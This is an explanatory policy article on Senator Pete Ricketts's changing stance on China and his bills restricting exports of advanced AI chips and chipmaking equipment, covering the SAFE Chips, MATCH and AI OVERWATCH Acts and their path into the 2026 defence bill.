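As governor, Ricketts invited Chinese companies to invest in Nebraska, and he now describes China's investments as a danger. China gave him reasons to change his mind, including its crackdown in Hong Kong and its growing military pressure on Taiwan. But neither *Red Alert* nor his 2026 column on spying mentions that he once led trade missions to China or held a different view, and neither explains what he thinks he got wrong.

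### Soybeans and security

Nebraska has a lot to lose from a break with China. In 2016 China bought more than a fifth of the state's farm exports, almost $1.4 billion out of $6.4 billion, according to Representative Don Bacon's office in *Rep. Bacon Statement on Impact of Chinese Tariffs on Nebraska's Ag Economy* (2018).

Ricketts argues that trade depends on security. In *Red Alert* he wrote that $5.3 trillion in goods, about 21 percent of world trade, passes through the South China Sea, and warned that Chinese aggression there could cut Nebraska's farmers off from their customers. This is a serious argument for deterring a war, because Japan and South Korea are among the state's largest trading partners. It does less to address Nebraska's customers in China, whom the state would lose in a war and could lose in a lesser dispute. Taiwan might buy more soybeans, but it has about 23 million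 people, compared with China's 1.4 billion.

His position is more coherent than his language suggests, because none of these bills would stop a farmer from selling soybeans to China. He wants to keep American weapons flowing to Taiwan and American capital away from China's military, and he is content for China to keep buying food. But China does not have to keep trade and security separate. In 2018 it responded to American tariffs on steel and aluminium by taxing farm goods, and it could respond to a law on Taiwan or technology in the same way. When Ricketts defended the tariffs in 2019, he said farmers had told him they would put up with the pain to get a fairer deal.

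## What does he want done about AI chips, and how far has he got?

Ricketts is content for China to buy American food, but he wants to stop it buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He gave most of his reasons in his office's *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). They amount to four premises:

1. Leadership in AI depends on compute, the total computing power available for training and running models.
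2. Compute depends on advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones.
3. China cannot make enough good chips itself, so it relies on American ones, whether smuggled or legally exported.
4. Chinese dominance in AI would be bad for the United States and the rest of the world.

He concludes that the United States must deny China the chips. People can accept his premises about compute and chips, which concern technology and industrial capacity, without sharing his view of China. The evidence that China is short of good chips is fairly strong. Its largest data centre running on domestic chips reportedly held only 9,000 of them, about 1 percent the size of the largest American data centre, according to FDD, a Washington institute that favours tighter controls (*Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race*, 2026).

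The fourth premise does come from his wider view of China. His office calls the contest "zero-sum" and cites Xi Jinping's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology to military use. In June 2026 Ricketts told Secretary of State Marco Rubio that a world in which China dominated AI would be "very bad", a remark his office published in *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026). Without this premise, selling a chip to China would be ordinary trade that benefits both sides, which is how he described business with China in 2018.

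### Selling to friends

Ricketts does not want to restrict chip sales everywhere. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy AI chips more or less freely. Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, though trusted companies could get exemptions. China, Russia and other adversaries remained cut off.

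Ricketts led a letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply on 15 May 2025. On 7 May he welcomed the Trump administration's plan to rescind it. He wanted a replacement that promoted "partnership with our friends and allies" and prevented China from capturing the world market, according to his office's *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

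That was a reasonable worry, since a country that cannot buy enough American chips may turn to Chinese ones. But the caps also limited how many chips could reach China through third countries. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were all capped. In December 2026 the Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, named the same three as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The caps alone would not have stopped this, but they would have left fewer chips in those countries to misuse.

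In late 2025 Ricketts held a hearing on AI in his East Asia subcommittee, and MeriTalk reported broad agreement between the parties. Chris Coons, a Democrat, cited an estimate from Lutnick that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, while the United States and its allies could make more than 10 million.

One witness, Chris Miller of Tufts University, said Chinese engineers could build models "almost as good" as American ones. If they can do that with far fewer chips, America's advantage in chips may give it a smaller lead in AI than Ricketts suggests, although more chips would presumably help China narrow the gap further. Another witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that China could already design decent chips but could not make them without foreign equipment. Ricketts acted on chips first and turned to the equipment four months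 later.

### The SAFE Chips Act and the H200

Ricketts and Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025 with two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would make the Commerce Department require a licence for any sale of advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and refuse every application. The ban would also cover companies based in those countries wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese firm could not buy the chips and put them in Malaysia. It could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned.

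His office described the ban as lasting at least 30 months, but the bill sets no end date. After 30 months, the Commerce Department could change which chips count as advanced if a majority of an interagency committee approved and Congress was briefed 30 days beforehand. A later administration could then shrink the ban considerably without a vote in Congress.

The definition relies mainly on total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more would fall under the ban. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The weaker H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is just below every threshold in the bill.

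Ricketts presented all this as "codifying President Trump's current AI chip limitations". Four days later, Trump changed those limits, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The January 2026 rule put the H200 and AMD's MI325X under more permissive licensing, according to Lawfare. The White House also set up a way to collect a 25 percent fee from exporters, Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

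The bill would therefore forbid sales that the president had decided to allow. The Jerusalem Post described it from the start as a way to stop the administration from loosening the rules. Ricketts was still promoting it on Fox Business in June 2026. The bill is his clearest break with Trump on China, although he still says he supports the president's policy. He had followed Trump's lead on tariffs and TikTok.

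### The machines that make the chips

Ricketts and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Jim Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, joined them. In his office's *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Ricketts called existing controls a "patchwork" that China bypassed through front companies. He also argued that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals, who take the sales that Americans have to refuse.

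Take ASML, the Dutch company whose deep ultraviolet immersion machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Suppose it wants to sell one to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work as follows:

- Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments would list the equipment that China cannot make for itself in enough quantity or quality. The bill puts immersion machines on the list from the start.
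- American diplomats would press the Dutch government to block such sales itself, and the departments would brief Congress on progress by day 90.
- By day 150, the departments would have to certify that the Dutch had acted or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Dutch were already taking concrete steps.
- If diplomacy failed, Commerce would claim authority over ASML's machine because of the American technology or parts in it, however small their share, and refuse the licence.

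ASML would also need a licence to repair SMIC's existing machines, update their software or train the people who run them, and Commerce would normally refuse. That could hurt SMIC sooner than being denied a new machine, because complex equipment needs constant upkeep. The bill puts especially tight restrictions on SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers, but it exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China from the countrywide ban. It has no expiry date, though Commerce could lift the controls on an ally that adopted its own.

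The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf, and American industry groups told Congress in September that the bill would damage diplomacy with allies, Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). They have a point, since a 150-day deadline backed by a threat is a harsh way to treat an ally. If even a trace of American content brings a machine under American law, foreign toolmakers would also have a reason to avoid American parts. The bill itself calls a negotiated agreement "the best and most sustainable path". Supporters reply that allies have had years to align their rules and have profited from the delay.

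The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

### What Banks's bill adds

On 30 April 2026 Ricketts co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, led by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It is less strict on the H200 than Ricketts's own bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require Commerce to refuse licences for chips scoring 21,000 or more, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which score about 36,000. Commerce would also have to refuse licences for most advanced chips first sold after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not get around the limit with a new chip scoring just under 21,000.

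Commerce could still approve sales of other advanced chips, but it would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days beforehand. It would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not help China's military and that the sale would not reduce America's lead in computing power. The bill would also cancel existing licences and pause new ones until two weeks after the administration had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

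For a chip seller such as Nvidia, the two bills would have these effects on a sale to a Chinese company:

| Nvidia chip | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Outside the ban | Possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | Banned | Possible after notice to Congress |
| Blackwell | Banned | Banned |

### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that leaving China would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese rivals, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. He has also called worries about military use overblown. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites the New York Times for both arguments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in November 2026 that older chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury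 secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Supporters of the bans answer that China's military has openly sought Nvidia's chips since 2019. They also argue, as Miller told Ricketts's subcommittee, that the United States has no control over a chip once it enters China. According to *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (IANS, 2026), Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, alleged that Nvidia had won approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, some to companies with reported military ties. Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its chips.

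Huang's argument depends on whether China would try less hard to build its own chips if it could buy American ones. Nobody has settled that question, and AI OVERWATCH would order the government to study it.

The sales figures weaken both sides' arguments. Nvidia said the H200 licences granted in May had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. A ban would therefore cost Nvidia little, and sales this small can hardly be keeping China dependent on American technology. But they also suggest a ban on licensed H200s would take little from China, which may be getting more from smuggling and remote access.

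### Innovation at home

Ricketts wants fewer obstacles to AI in the United States. "If we do things that hamper that innovation, we're going to lose," he said on Fox Business in June 2026, as excerpted in his office's *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China* (2026). He also supports data centres, which Dan Osborn opposed in the 2026 Senate race. This fits the same argument, because a country needs data centres to turn chips into usable compute.

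Ricketts and Warren back the same chip export bills but seem to disagree about regulating AI in the United States. Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". In the June interview, Ricketts treated slower innovation as the route to Chinese dominance, a view that is hard to reconcile with rules that would slow American companies. But if the United States has the large lead in compute that he describes, it could presumably adopt some domestic rules and still stay ahead of China.

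Ricketts too accepts some harm to innovation, evidently because he thinks the security gain is worth it. Industry groups say the export bills would stifle innovation, and Nvidia and the toolmakers would lose customers whose money could fund research.

### December 2026

These bills have the best chance of passing as part of the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Provisions in an early version can still be removed. In 2025 the Senate's version included Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

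By September 2026, Senate Republicans had agreed to put the MATCH Act into a large package of amendments to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. On 3 December Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The package contains three bills:

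- **AI OVERWATCH** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.
- **The Chip Security Act**, led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would keep its 150-day deadline for allies, but negotiators softened its servicing rules. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China and would no longer face an outright ban.

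The package includes a weaker version of one of Ricketts's own bills, but not the SAFE Chips Act. That bill had ten sponsors by February 2026, including Banks and Warren, but had not moved beyond the Banking Committee, according to BillTrack50. Congress is close to accepting his position on Blackwell and on chipmaking equipment, but the H200, the chip he and Trump disagree about most, would remain available case by case.

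The Banking Committee questioned Huang the same day Scott gave his support. Huang had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Investigators have not established that he knowingly helped China, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

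Ricketts asked whether Huang had misled the board. Huang replied that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to it. Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of board members, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. These questions were about Huang's honesty and did little to settle which chips Nvidia should be allowed to sell.

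The bills' supporters gained most from Huang's admission that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. It helps Cotton's tracking bill more directly than it helps anything Ricketts has written. Banks said the hearing had "made the case" for passing the measures at once, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). But Scott had approved them shortly before the hearing began, so the preceding weeks of scandal probably mattered more than the testimony.

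Trump's own position is less clear. Sources told Caputo and Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had approved new curbs on chip sales three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

On 6 December Mike Waltz, the incoming White House press secretary, said that sending advanced technology to China was "banned by law", according to Prokerala's *Incoming White House press secretary says China chip exports 'banned by law'*. The limits on AI chips are still Commerce Department rules, which the administration can change without Congress, as it did for the H200 in January.
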